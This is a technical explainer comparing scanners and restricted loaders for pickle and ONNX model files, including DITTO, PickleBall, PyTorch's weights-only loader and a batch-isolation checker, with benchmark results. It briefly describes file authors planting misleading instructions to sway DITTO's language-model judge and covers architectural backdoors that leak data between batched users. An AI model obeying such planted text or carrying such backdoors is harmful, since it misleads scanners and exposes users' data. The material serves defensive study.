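The language model receives a list of the risky names and the states that survived the extraction. Its instructions treat any action as malicious unless it is needed to load the scanned model's structure and weights. For each risky name, the language model describes how the file uses it and labels the intention benign, malicious or uncertain. It also gives an overall verdict, "likely benign" or "likely malicious", with reasons. The default language model is DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, an open model that DITTO reaches through a commercial hosting service. That service therefore receives the extracted states, which matters if the scanned model is confidential.

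External calls remain a problem because the trace doesn't include their code, so the language model has to rely on what it learned in training about each function. This probably works well for `getattr` or a common NumPy function, which many tutorials describe, but a class from a company's private library is harder. With the `TextReader` class from Python's documentation, a language model might well infer from the saved filename that loading opens a file, but the trace doesn't show that it does.

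The language model also reads text written by the file's author, who could use it to try to influence the verdict. Qin and colleagues tested this once, with misleading instructions in a trace of more than 800 sensitive states, and DITTO still recognised the attack. One successful test is little evidence that DITTO would withstand someone who can keep trying. The trace is more dependable than the verdict here, because the emulator produces it by fixed rules and a person can check the language model's reasoning against it.

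### Results on PickleBench

To compare DITTO with other scanners, Qin and colleagues assembled PickleBench, a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files ranging from 42 bytes to 31.7 GB. Of these, 336, including most of the malicious ones, came from the PickleBall study by Kellas and colleagues. The other 715 came from Qin and colleagues' own study of scanners: 685 popular models for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result, 21 that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" although inspection found nothing malicious, and nine malicious files they built to test weaknesses in existing scanners.

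They checked the labels by hand and reclassified one supposedly malicious file from the older collection as harmless. The harmless files aren't a random sample from Hugging Face. The 21 "unsafe" models were included because a scanner had flagged them, and the 685 unscanned ones may be unusual in ways that are hard to guess.

The results combine false positives and false negatives in an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect scanner:

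F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of malicious files the scanner catches, FP is the number of harmless files it flags, and FN is the number of malicious files it misses. DITTO's figures are averages over three runs because a language model's output can vary.

| Scanner | F1 | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Seconds per file | Files scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 0.966 | 0% | 0.7% | 4.211 | 1,051 (100%) |
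| ModelScan | 0.776 | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.162 | 833 (79.3%) |
| PickleScan | 0.382 | 0% | 28.7% | 0.206 | 1,033 (98.3%) |
| Fickling | 0.147 | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.247 | 1,039 (98.9%) |

DITTO is clearly the most accurate of the four and by far the slowest. The language model accounts for about 96% of its running time, while the trace takes less than a fifth of a second.

The error rates leave out unreadable files, which makes the older tools look better. ModelScan passed seven malicious files as harmless, which is 8.4% of the malicious files it could read, so it must have read 83 of the 92 and caught 76. PickleScan's false-negative rate is zero, but it failed to read seven of the malicious files the authors built. A website that treated unreadable files as clean would let those seven through. Rejecting unreadable files would be safer, but would also turn away some harmless models.

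DITTO raises fewer false positives than the three older scanners because its trace shows how a file uses functions like `getattr`. One YOLO model uses `getattr` to fetch the method that runs the network's detection component, and another model uses it to look up fixed training settings. A weather model from ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, sets up ordinary network layers with `functools.partial`, which fixes some of a function's arguments in advance. The older scanners flagged all three models, and DITTO passed them.

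DITTO raised 20 false alarms over its three runs. In 13, the trace didn't contain enough information to establish that an operation was harmless, so the language model flagged the file as a precaution. One such file rebuilt a NumPy array from an unusual saved state. In the other seven, the language model described an ordinary reconstruction and found nothing malicious, but still classed the file as likely malicious. The order of the fields in the output form may contribute to this. The published version puts the verdict before the reasoning, so a language model that fills in the fields in order gives its verdict before it has written out the analysis. Swapping the two fields would be a simple change and might remove some of these errors.

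### Why Fickling flags nearly everything

Fickling's false-positive rate was 99.5%, yet Trail of Bits reported that Fickling, its own tool, passed 99% of clean files. The results differ because the two tests measured different features. Trail of Bits tested Fickling's allowlist for machine learning models. Qin and colleagues describe a default allowlist with only a few built-in Python names, such as `set` and `bool`, which matches Fickling's general safety check. Nearly every real model imports something from a machine learning library, so nearly every model fails that check.

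The scoring made this worse. Qin and colleagues needed a yes-or-no answer from every scanner, so they counted even the mildest warning from Fickling's general check as a verdict of malicious. That warning means little more than that the file contains something unfamiliar. The 99.5% is a fair measure of what happens if someone uses the default check to decide whether to load a file, but it doesn't cover the machine learning allowlist, for which they give no result.

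Results from other tests of Fickling differ even more. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, tested Fickling on the PickleBall files and on 727 files they had collected from Hugging Face. Ali and Case (2026) also used the PickleBall files in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*.

| Test of Fickling | Harmless files passed | Malicious files caught |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, machine learning allowlist | 99% | 100% |
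| Qin and colleagues, PickleBench | 0.5% | 98.8% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, own collection | 85.7% | 57.1% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, PickleBall files | 57.1% | 88.2% |
| Ali and Case, PickleBall files | 0% | 2.4% |

The last row is strange, because a scanner that flagged everything would also have caught all the malicious files. Ali and Case explain that Fickling couldn't parse PyTorch archives and crashed on some opcodes. They seem to have counted a failed scan as a false alarm if the file was harmless and as a miss if it was malicious. Ohayon and colleagues probably left failed scans out, since their F1 score for Fickling on their own collection, 0.63, is higher than those two percentages would give across all 727 files. The tests also used different versions of Fickling. A scanner's published error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which feature the testers ran and how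 they treated files it couldn't read.

The machine learning allowlist would probably still do worse than DITTO on YOLO models. One of Trail of Bits' conditions for a safe import is that it can't read an object's attributes, which is all `getattr` does. An allowlist that follows this condition has to block every model that needs `getattr`, including the harmless ones.

### Changing DITTO's parts

Qin and colleagues also ran DITTO without the extraction step, giving the language model the complete trace, and with two other language models in place of DeepSeek's.

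| Version | Files not analysed | False positives | Malicious files missed | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0.966 | 4.211 |
| Without extraction | 8 | 50 | 0 | 0.785 | 6.750 |
| With GPT-4.1-nano | 0 | 3 | 24 | 0.830 | 1.499 |
| With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.132 |

Extraction cuts the average input to the language model from about 255,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models read) to about 28,000. The longest trace shrinks from 11.1 million tokens to about 196,000. Without extraction, DITTO couldn't analyse eight files, probably because their traces were too long, although the paper doesn't give the cause. False positives also rose from 7 to 50 without extraction, even though the complete trace contains everything in the shorter one. The extra states were all routine, but the language model apparently classified some of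 them as suspicious.

A classifier can also have too little information. Ohayon and colleagues propose a scanner that uses only the frequency of each opcode in a file, ignoring names and arguments. Their best version took less than a millisecond per file and reached an F1 of 0.90 on their own collection. When they trained it on that collection and tested it on the PickleBall files, it still caught 93% of the malicious files but passed only 61% of the harmless ones. Harmless models from different libraries evidently have very different mixtures of opcodes, and a classifier without information about what a file calls can't distinguish an unfamiliar library from an attack.

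The choice of language model matters at least as much as the extraction. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. According to Qin and colleagues, these were obvious demonstrations, such as files that run a command to print a message but do no damage. They count as misses under the instructions given to the language model, because printing a message isn't part of loading a network. This definition of malice is stricter than one based on damage, but it seems better for a scanner, because a file that can run a command to print a message could as easily run a different command.

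With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a small Google model, DITTO made no errors. This is encouraging because the trace and the extraction were the same with every model, so the errors with other models came from the judging. DITTO's accuracy therefore depends on the language model, and an organization that changes the model, or whose provider updates it, would have to run the tests again. The differences in speed are weak evidence about the models themselves, because they depend partly on the companies' servers.

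### False alarms at a realistic base rate

Almost 9% of the files in PickleBench are malicious. On a public website the share is far smaller: Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face, or about 39 per 100,000. The chance that a flagged file is really malicious depends heavily on this base rate. If *p* is the share of malicious files, then

P(malicious, given an alarm) = *p* × (1 − FNR) / [*p* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*) × FPR]

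where FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates. For DITTO, *p* is 0.00039, the false-negative rate is zero and the false-positive rate is 0.007. Out of 100,000 files, DITTO would catch all 39 malicious ones and wrongly flag 0.7% of the other 99,961, which is about 700. Only about one alarm in 19 would be real. The same calculation for each scanner, ignoring files that it can't read, gives:

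| Scanner | True alarms per 100,000 files | False alarms per 100,000 files | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 39 | 700 | 5.3% |
| ModelScan | 36 | 4,900 | 0.7% |
| PickleScan | 39 | 28,700 | 0.14% |
| Fickling, default check | 39 | 99,500 | 0.04% |

These numbers are rough. They hold only if PickleBench's error rates carry over to ordinary uploads and the base rate is the same for pickle files as for the mix of formats that Ali and Case scanned. Ali and Case may also have missed some models beyond the 41 they detected, and they looked for harmful behaviour, so they wouldn't have counted a file that just prints a message. A higher base rate would improve every row of the table, but even if it were three times as high, about six of every seven DITTO alarms would still be false.

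A scanner that catches every malicious file would need a false-positive rate of about 0.04%, or one harmless file in 2,560, for half of its alarms to be real at this base rate. PickleBench is too small to show that any scanner is this good. Even the version of DITTO with Gemini, which flagged none of the 959 harmless files, could have an actual false-positive rate of around 0.3%, or about 300 false alarms per 100,000 files. Demonstrating a rate of 0.04% with reasonable confidence would take about 7,700 harmless files with no false alarms.

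A website could probably handle 700 false alarms per 100,000 files. At ten minutes per report, checking all the alarms would take about 120 hours, compared with nearly 4,800 for PickleScan's. DITTO's reports should also be quicker to check, because PickleScan's list a dangerous import without showing how the file uses it. For someone deciding about a single download, a DITTO alarm raises the chance that the file is malicious from about 1 in 2,560 to about 1 in 19, which is a good reason to look for a safetensors copy.

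## PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted loader: predicting what a harmless model needs

DITTO needs a language model's judgement because it's often impossible to tell from a pickle file's trace whether a call is harmless. A restricted loader uses an allowlist instead. PyTorch has one fixed list for all models. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, computes a separate list for each class of model by analysing the source code of the library that defines the class.

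### Why the file alone can't settle the question

As the `TextReader` example showed, the effect of an external call depends on library code outside the file and on the installed version. Python's dynamic types add another difficulty, because a class may not exist until loading starts. PyTorch has a function that disassembles a checkpoint and lists every callable outside the loader's allowlist. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* warns that this list can be incomplete, and gives NumPy's number types as an example. NumPy builds the class for a number type while the file loads, so the class's name doesn't appear among the file's imports. A user can approve every name on the list and still get an error about a missing class. For 32-bit floating-point numbers, that class is `numpy.dtype[float32]` with NumPy versions before 1.25 and `numpy.dtypes.Float32DType` with later ones. The same file therefore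 produces objects of different classes depending on the installed NumPy version, and the class can't be determined from the opcodes alone.

Reading the library's source works, but it is slow, and few users would do it for every model they download. Kellas and colleagues did it for `ner-english-fast`, a model from the flair library that finds names in English text and has over a million downloads. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of its imports as suspicious. The researchers went through the model's operations by hand, then read flair's source code to check that the library would normally produce them, and concluded that the model was harmless.

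Both restricted loaders replace the hard question, what a function does, with an easier one, whether a harmless model has any need for it.

### PyTorch's fixed allowlist

PyTorch's `torch.load` function has a setting called `weights_only`. With the setting on, PyTorch uses its own version of the pickle machine, which never imports anything. As PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py* explains, when a file names a callable, the loader looks the name up in a fixed dictionary of approved objects, and stops with an error if the name isn't there. The default dictionary is short:

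- PyTorch's own types, such as `Tensor`, `Size` and the types for storage and numbers
- the PyTorch functions that rebuild tensors
- `Parameter`, the class for trainable weights
- `OrderedDict` and `Counter` from Python's standard library

These names are enough to load a state dict, which is a dictionary of a network's weights, but loading a whole network saved as a Python object also requires the network's class. PyTorch has long recommended saving only the state dict.

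The setting first appeared in 2022 as an option, and PyTorch (2025) made it the default in version 2.6, released that January. Before the release, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki warned users in *BC-Breaking Change* that saved networks would fail to load, and that NumPy arrays and customised tensor types would need extra approval. The post also cites, as a reason for the change, an intern at ByteDance who had sabotaged the training of large models, partly by putting malicious code in checkpoints.

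When the loader refuses a file, the error message gives users the usual choice of turning the protection off or adding the missing name to the allowlist. During loading, the loader can then call an added function, or create instances of an added class and restore their state. PyTorch tells users to do either only if they trust the source, and it recommends turning the setting off for old checkpoints that contain a whole network. This advice is practical, but following it removes the protection from the files that need the most scrutiny.

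A library's developers are better placed than users to extend PyTorch's allowlist. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* describes how Megatron Core, a library for training large models, adds its own classes to the list. Megatron Core also has a narrower loader for one kind of extra data in its checkpoints, which accepts only plain containers, numbers and the pieces of a tensor. Flair's developers instead made their loading function turn the protection off, because flair models need callables outside the default list. A user who follows the model's instructions may never learn that the protection existed.

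Kellas and colleagues measured how often PyTorch's default allowlist is too short. They took the 1,500 most popular of 4,553 Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle models, used Fickling to list each file's callables, and compared the names with the allowlist. Files from 74 repositories failed to download or trace. Of the remaining 1,426 repositories, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the loader would refuse. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

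The true share could be somewhat different. The study compared lists of names without loading the files, so it would have missed any class created only during loading. But it counted any repository with at least one refused file, even if the other files load normally. Kellas and colleagues note that people who adapt large language models often upload their training settings as an extra pickle file, which isn't needed to run the model.

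Only 36 distinct callables outside the allowlist appeared in the 219 repositories, many of them from NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers library. Adding all 36 to the default list would make them available to every file, and each library accommodated this way would make the list more useful to attackers. For example, if the list included an unusual function that flair models need, a file that purports to be a speech model could use it too.

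### Bugs in the restricted loader

An allowlist also doesn't help if the loader has a bug. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*, an entry in a public database of open-source software vulnerabilities, a malicious file could run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with `weights_only` on. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.6.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a second flaw, disclosed in January 2026, through which a malicious checkpoint could corrupt the loading program's memory and possibly run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed it. Someone who turned on `weights_only` years ago and never updated PyTorch has much less protection than they probably think.

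PyTorch's developers try to prevent memory corruption during restricted loading but say it may still be possible. Restricted loading also doesn't protect against files that exhaust the machine's resources. A file can load successfully but produce an object that causes trouble later, such as a tensor of indices that makes other code read memory out of bounds. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* still equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code.

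PyTorch announced that `torch.load` can also read safetensors files directly as of version 2.13, released in July 2026. When a model comes in both pickle and safetensors formats, loading the safetensors file is simpler because it has no callables to approve.

### Deriving the list from the library's source

PickleBall starts from the class of object that the user expects to load. When someone loads a flair model with flair's loading function, flair's source code defines that class. Pickle saves an object by saving its attributes, then the attributes of those attributes, and so on, so the class definition should reveal most of the callables that a harmless file needs.

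The most direct evidence of what a harmless model needs would be the program that trained and saved it, but people rarely publish that program with the model. The program could have attached extra attributes to the model object before saving it, but Kellas and colleagues assume that such additions seldom matter, because others can use the model only if it behaves as the library's class definition leads them to expect.

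PickleBall uses Joern, an existing program analysis tool, to translate the library's source into a code property graph. The graph combines the program's syntax tree with information about how control and data move through it, in a form that other programs can query. Joern also tries to infer the type of each variable, and PickleBall's algorithm runs on the syntax tree with those types attached. Unlike Fickling, which builds its syntax tree from the model file, PickleBall works from the library's source, so it can produce its policy before anyone has downloaded a model.

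The policy has two sets:

- Allowed imports are the classes and functions that a file may refer to. A file may also create an empty instance of an allowed class.
- Allowed invocations are the callables that a file may call with arguments, as the REDUCE opcode does. Each of these is also an allowed import.

### The algorithm on a two-class library

Kellas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library, which looks like this in slightly shortened form:

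```
def read_weights(filename):
    ...  # reads a file and returns a Tensor

class Tensor:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (read_weights, (self.filename,))

class Model:
    def __init__(self, weights: Tensor):
        self.weights = weights
```

The algorithm keeps a queue of classes to examine, starting with only `Model`. It takes one class at a time and applies one of two rules.

If the class has a `__reduce__` method, pickle rebuilds its instances by calling the function that method returns. The algorithm adds that function to both sets and queues the types of its arguments and of any saved state. Otherwise, pickle creates an empty instance and fills in its attributes. In that case, the algorithm adds the class only to the allowed imports and queues its subclasses and the types of its attributes.

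| Class examined | New allowed imports | New allowed invocations | New in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Model` | `Model` | none | `Tensor` |
| `Tensor` | `read_weights` | `read_weights` | none |

The table leaves out the filename, which is a plain string that pickle can write without importing anything. The queue is empty after two steps. As with DITTO's worklist, the algorithm never examines anything twice, so it always finishes.

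`Tensor` is in neither set, although every model has one. Its `__reduce__` method makes pickle write a call to `read_weights`, and that function creates the tensor, so a harmless file never names the `Tensor` class. Lifted into Python, loading a saved model would look roughly like this:

```
from library import Model, read_weights
_var0 = Model.__new__(Model)
_var1 = read_weights("weights.bin")
_var0.weights = _var1
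result = _var0
```

The policy allows every line. `timedelta` is harmless, but if the file also called it, PickleBall would raise an error because nothing in the definition of `Model` needs a length of time.

The algorithm includes subclasses because a Python variable that normally holds a `Model` can also hold an instance of any of its subclasses. This makes the import set large. For CONCH, a library for analysing images of tissue, the one model in the test used three imports, while the policy allowed 822. For YOLOv11, the figures were 63 and 1,816.

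The set of invocations is much smaller, which is the main benefit of keeping the two sets separate. In 14 of the 16 libraries that Kellas and colleagues analysed, it had 61 entries, and the largest had 64. The sizes are probably so similar because nearly all of these entries come from PyTorch. Joern couldn't analyse much of PyTorch's code, so PickleBall uses the weights-only loader's allowlist for that part. PickleBall is therefore more permissive than PyTorch mainly in which classes a file may create, and hardly at all in which functions it may call. That seems sensible. Importing a class or restoring an instance can still run some code, but that code comes from a library the user has already chosen to trust.

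### Stub objects for unexpected names

When a user loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's `pickle` module and enforces the policy. It drops some older opcodes. The policy identifies callables by name, so PickleBall also prevents a file from renaming them.

A strict loader would stop at the first name outside the policy. This would reject many harmless models, because the people who train them sometimes attach extra objects. Suppose someone trains the toy `Model`, then adds an attribute containing a `RunLog` object with the date and settings of the training run. The policy doesn't include `RunLog` because the definition of `Model` doesn't mention it, but the model can make predictions without it.

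PickleBall solves this with what its developers call lazy enforcement. When a file imports a name outside the policy, PickleBall creates a stub instead of importing it and continues loading. The stub is an empty object that records the name and raises a security error if anything calls it or tries to use it. If nothing uses the `RunLog` stored in its attribute, the user never notices. If the file tries to call the forbidden function, the error stops it. The same happens if the library's code tries to use the stub later, even a week later.

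Twelve flair models in the evaluation loaded only because of this feature. Its drawback is that a model may load without an error and then fail during use. Kellas and colleagues looked for such failures by running the models with stubs on much larger sets of text, speech and images. None of the models used a stub, and all gave the same results as when loaded normally.

### The evaluation

Kellas and colleagues searched the most popular pickle models on Hugging Face for libraries with their own model classes and found 16 that suited the test. They collected 252 harmless models made with these libraries. They also used 84 malicious models, 82 from earlier studies of Hugging Face and two they had built themselves to test scanners.

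The PickleBall paper tested each harmless model by loading the file through the library's own function and running one prediction. PickleBall passed if it raised no error and the result matched the one from ordinary loading. It passed on 201 of the 252 models, or 79.8%. The paper also tested every malicious model under each library's policy. PickleBall blocked them all because no policy included the functions their attacks needed.

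They ran three other tools on the same files. ModelTracer is a scanner that loads the model and watches which system calls it makes.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged, of 84 | Harmless models accepted, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | 84 | 157 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |

The two loaders stopped every attack but refused many harmless models, while the two scanners refused fewer harmless models but missed attacks. ModelTracer missed nearly half of the malicious models because it checks only for a few kinds of system call, such as those that start a program or open a network connection, and ignores file reads and writes.

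The perfect scores against malicious models call for the same caution as other results from small collections, especially since nobody wrote these files with PickleBall's policies in mind. A harder and more interesting test would use files written by an attacker who had read the policy.

Loading with PickleBall was 2.62% slower on average than with the version of the pickle machine written in Python. Python normally uses a faster version written in C, so a user who switches to PickleBall would see a larger slowdown. Producing a policy took between 9 and 30 seconds per library and has to be repeated only when the library changes.

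### Which models PickleBall adds

The overall figure of 79.8% hides large differences between libraries:

| Library | Models | Accepted by the weights-only loader | Accepted by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other eleven | 149 | 149 | 149 |

PickleBall makes no difference for eleven libraries, because their models already load under PyTorch's default list. Its benefit comes entirely from 46 models in four other libraries. PickleBall also fails on two MeloTTS models that the weights-only loader accepts. Both load correctly, but while making a prediction they open another pickle file, which calls something the policy doesn't allow. The weights-only loader was tested only on loading, so the test wouldn't have detected a problem during prediction.

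YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Without them, PickleBall would have accepted 182 of 189 models, or 96%. Kellas and colleagues attribute the YOLO failures to inconsistent names, since a YOLO file may refer to a class as `models.common.Conv` when the policy lists it as `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. For the 36 failures among YOLOv11 models, Qin and colleagues instead point to customised or potentially harmful callables such as `getattr`. PickleBall could handle inconsistent names with a small addition, a table of alternative names, but a policy that lets files call `getattr` would give up much of the protection. Each explanation may be right for some of the models.

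Five other failures came from flair and PyAnnote, a library for processing speech. In four, the library used an object that someone had attached after creating the model. The fifth was an old PyAnnote model that needs a class from an earlier version. The current library keeps an empty definition of that class so that old files still load, but nothing else in the code refers to it, so the algorithm never reached it. An auditor who read only the current source could easily miss it too.

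The test collection was also harder than ordinary use. Kellas and colleagues deliberately chose libraries with their own classes, so PyTorch's loader refused 38% of the harmless models, compared with 15.4% of repositories in the compatibility study. If PickleBall accepted the same proportion of refused models elsewhere, and refused the same proportion of those PyTorch's loader accepts, the share refused would fall from 15.4% to about 9%. This estimate is rough because the mix of libraries is different, but it reflects the practical gain better than the test's rise in acceptance from 62% to 80%.

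### How far the guarantee extends

Kellas and colleagues guarantee that PickleBall will raise an error if a file calls something its class doesn't need, and will load any object that conforms to the class definition. Both guarantees depend on Joern getting the syntax tree and the types right. Mistakes in that analysis can change which functions and classes are in the policy, but PickleBall still won't let a file call a function outside the allowed invocations.

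Such mistakes are unavoidable in Python. Consider a class that chooses one of its parts from a settings file:

```
self.decoder = DECODERS[config["decoder"]]()
```

The type of `decoder` depends on a string that isn't in the source code. An analysis can include every class in the `DECODERS` table, which makes the policy broader than necessary, or it can miss them, and then harmless models may fail. The small set of invocations limits the damage if the policy is too broad, and the stubs limit it if classes are missing.

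Joern can't analyze the attributes of classes written in C, sometimes fails to find a library's dependencies, and doesn't support some newer Python syntax or type descriptions in comments. Kellas and colleagues worked around these gaps by hand. They copied missing dependencies into the analysis and edited the source code of five libraries, changing between about 10 and 100 lines in each. Four of the five were flair, PyAnnote and the two YOLO libraries, so all 46 additional models came from libraries they had edited by hand. They regard this as an engineering problem that better tools will solve, and they may well be right, but they haven't yet shown that PickleBall can work without manual help on the libraries where it is most useful.

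Policies also have to be updated as the libraries change. When FlagEmbedding, one of the 16, released an update after the evaluation, the old and new policies were 90% the same and loaded the same models. Kellas and colleagues suggest that a library's developers could generate a policy for each release and distribute it with the code. Users would not have to run the analysis or edit anything, and the developers would be the first to notice if the policy rejected their own models.

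Neither loader examines what an approved function does with its arguments, so an attacker might be able to combine approved calls in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on either loader and leave the question to future research. A restricted loader at least reduces the amount of code to review. A reviewer of one of these policies would have to read about 60 functions, along with any code that runs when the loader restores an allowed class, and could do so once for each release of the library.

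## ONNX graphs and the Batch Isolation Checker

A pickle file can call ordinary Python code, so even PickleBall leaves about 60 functions to review. The graphs in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) files contain no Python calls. A public standard defines what each operator does and describes the format as an intermediate representation. Exporting a model to ONNX already produces this representation, so an auditor can analyse the graph without lifting it first.

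### One layer in ONNX

ONNX files are binary, but written out as text, the layer `relu(x @ W + b)` would look roughly like this:

```
model  format version 10, standard operator set version 21
graph  "layer"
  input        x : float32 [N, 784]
  initializer  W : float32 [784, 10]
  initializer  b : float32 [10]
  node         MatMul(x, W) -> t1
  node         Add(t1, b)   -> t2
  node         Relu(t2)     -> y
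  output       y : float32 [N, 10]
```

In the ONNX specification, the outermost record is the model, which specifies the format version and the operator sets that the file uses. The model contains a graph, which has inputs, outputs, a list of nodes and stored values called initializers, mostly weights. Each node specifies one operator, the values it takes and the values it produces. A node can also have attributes, which are settings fixed in the file, such as the axis along which to take a maximum.

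Every tensor has an element type, here 32-bit floating-point numbers, and usually a shape. `N` is the number of inputs the network processes together, and it has no value until those inputs arrive. As in StableHLO, each name receives a value only once. Each node may use only values from earlier in the list, so the graph has no cycles and a tool can analyse it in one pass from top to bottom.

ONNX represents branches and loops with nodes that contain their own graphs. An `If` node has one graph for each branch, and a `Loop` node has a graph that the runtime repeats. These inner graphs can use values from the graph around them. A tool that looked only at the top-level nodes would miss the nodes in the inner graphs.

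Operator sets have version numbers, and a runtime must either support every operator in the declared sets or reject the model. Once an operator is published as stable, later versions of the set must not change what it does. This is a big improvement on pickle, where the effect of a call depends on the installed version of a library.

An ONNX file can also define functions built from other operators. The specification lets a runtime replace such a function with its own faster implementation, so the definition an auditor reads isn't necessarily the code that runs. The two should do the same thing, but nothing in the file guarantees that they do.

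### What the official checker verifies

The `check_model` function in ONNX's Python library tests whether a file follows the rules of the format. According to ONNX's documentation, the function raises an error if, for example, the format version is missing or newer than the checker's own, or if the file doesn't declare its operator sets. By default it checks only operators from the built-in sets.

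The ONNX security assurance case (ONNX, 2026) describes the checker as a best-effort tool and warns that a model can pass even if some of its nodes violate the specification. Loading a model doesn't run the checker, so a program that needs these checks has to call it explicitly.

The checker can also run shape inference, which works out each tensor's shape from the input shapes. In the example, it gives `t1`, `t2` and `y` the shape `[N, 10]`. If the file declares a different shape, either the declaration is wrong or shape inference has a bug, a possibility noted in ONNX's source code.

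Shape inference often can't determine every tensor's shape. In ONNX's example, joining tensors of shapes (5, 2) and (7, 2) end to end gives (12, 2), but joining (5, 2) and (*N*, 2) gives only (*M*, 2), where *M* is a new unknown, because the tool doesn't do arithmetic on symbols. Inference may also stop where the graph computes a tensor's new shape while running.

Like Java's bytecode verification, these checks can show only that a graph is well formed, not that it is harmless.

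### No operator for starting a process

ONNX's standard operators take and return tensors. Some tensors contain text, but no standard operator treats that text as a command or a web address. The specification describes a graph as a "side-effect-free" computation, which rules out starting a process.

To establish that an ONNX graph can't start a process, a tool only has to compare the operator in every node, including the nodes of inner graphs and functions, with the standard list. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this check, because the tool doesn't need to know whether the graph will finish. No tool can always determine that, since an ONNX loop can run until some computed condition changes.

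The comparison is necessary because an ONNX graph can use operators from outside the standard list. The specification lets a model declare additional operator sets, and a separate library supplies their code, although Digregorio and colleagues write that a graph can contain only a limited set of predefined operators.

The program that reads the graph can still have bugs. ONNX's assurance case says that its core library never runs shell commands and is meant to parse untrusted files without corrupting memory, but doesn't guarantee that a file can't exhaust the machine's memory or processor time. Automated testing with malformed inputs is at an early stage, and ONNX doesn't yet consider its reference implementation, which executes graphs, safe for untrusted models in production. Most users run their models with other software, such as Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, which the assurance case doesn't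 cover.

### Tensors in other files

ONNX has no standard operator like `read_bias`, the call that fetched a layer's bias from disk in an earlier example, but a model can still load its bias from a separate file. A developer can leave a tensor's values out of the model file and record where to find them:

```
initializer  b : float32 [10]
  location   bias.bin
  offset     0
  length     40
```

The ten numbers take four bytes each, which gives the length of 40. Large models need this feature because the underlying file format limits each file to 2 GiB, according to ONNX's source code. The read normally happens while the model is loading, before any operator runs, and it isn't a node in the graph, so even a perfect check of the operators would miss it.

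ONNX's *External Data* requires a data file's location to be relative to the model's folder and forbids paths that lead up out of it. Each loader has to enforce this rule itself, and some have failed to. OSV's *CVE-2026-27489*, *CVE-2026-34446* and *CVE-2026-34447* (all published on 1 April 2026) describe flaws that let a model make ONNX's library read files outside the permitted folder. Version 1.21.0 fixed them. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Tract-Onnx package* lists the same kind of flaw in tract, a separate library for loading ONNX models, and notes that the file's contents could end up in the model's output.

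ONNX's *External Data Security* describes several layers of protection that the ONNX library now has. The library resolves a path to its real location and confirms that this is inside the model's folder. Where the operating system allows, it also has the system refuse to open anything outside that folder. Before reading, the library compares the offset and length with the file's actual size, so a 1 KB data file can't make it reserve petabytes of memory.

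An auditor can list every external data file the model refers to and reject the model if any of them didn't come with it. The approval should cover the data files as well as the graph, since someone could otherwise replace the weights later without changing the ONNX file. ONNX lets the model include a checksum for each data file, but it's optional, and whoever wrote the model also wrote the checksum.

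### Keeping users apart in a batch

A model can also do harm using only standard operators such as multiplication, comparison and copying, which are enough to give a wrong answer on purpose or to put one customer's data into another customer's result. Harmless networks need the same operators, so no list of permitted operators can prevent this, and an auditor has to follow the data through the graph.

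*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) did this for one important property, the separation of users' data within a batch. Companies that serve models to many people usually process several requests together, as a batch, because this uses hardware more efficiently. In the example layer, `x` might have one row for each user. Each user expects a result that depends only on their own row, but ONNX doesn't require this. Someone who alters the graph before a company deploys it could make it pass data between users.

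This can also happen by accident. Earlier studies that Küchler and colleagues cite found leaks in some mixture-of-experts models, which divide work among specialised parts of the network. In one common design, each part selects what to process from the whole batch, so one user's input can affect how another's is processed.

The Batch Isolation Checker, by Küchler and colleagues, tries to prove that each user's output is independent of everyone else's input, a property called non-interference. It uses taint analysis, which labels the inputs and tracks where they can go. Taint analysis of ordinary programs usually looks for possible leaks, because complicated control flow makes it difficult to prove that there are none. ONNX graphs have much simpler control flow, so the checker can use taint analysis to prove that there is no leak.

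### Two numbers instead of a set of users

For every tensor in the graph, the checker creates a shadow tensor of the same shape. Each element of the shadow tensor has a label showing which users could have influenced the corresponding number. The checker labels the inputs by user, gives the weights a neutral label, propagates them all through the graph, and examines the labels on the outputs.

The checker labels each value with the lowest and highest user numbers it depends on, which is enough to distinguish values that depend on no user, exactly one user or several. If the two user numbers are equal, the value depends on one user, and if they differ, it depends on at least two. A label of (1,3) doesn't show whether user 2 was also involved, but the model fails the check either way. Storing the full set of users for each value would take a lot of resources, because a batch of 64 has 2⁶⁴ possible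 sets and a model can have billions of values.

A label also has a set of flags, which mainly records whether the value could be random. When an operator combines two values, the checker combines their labels:

(*F*₁, *a*₁, *b*₁) ⋆ (*F*₂, *a*₂, *b*₂) = (*F*₁ ∪ *F*₂, min(*a*₁, *a*₂), max(*b*₁, *b*₂))

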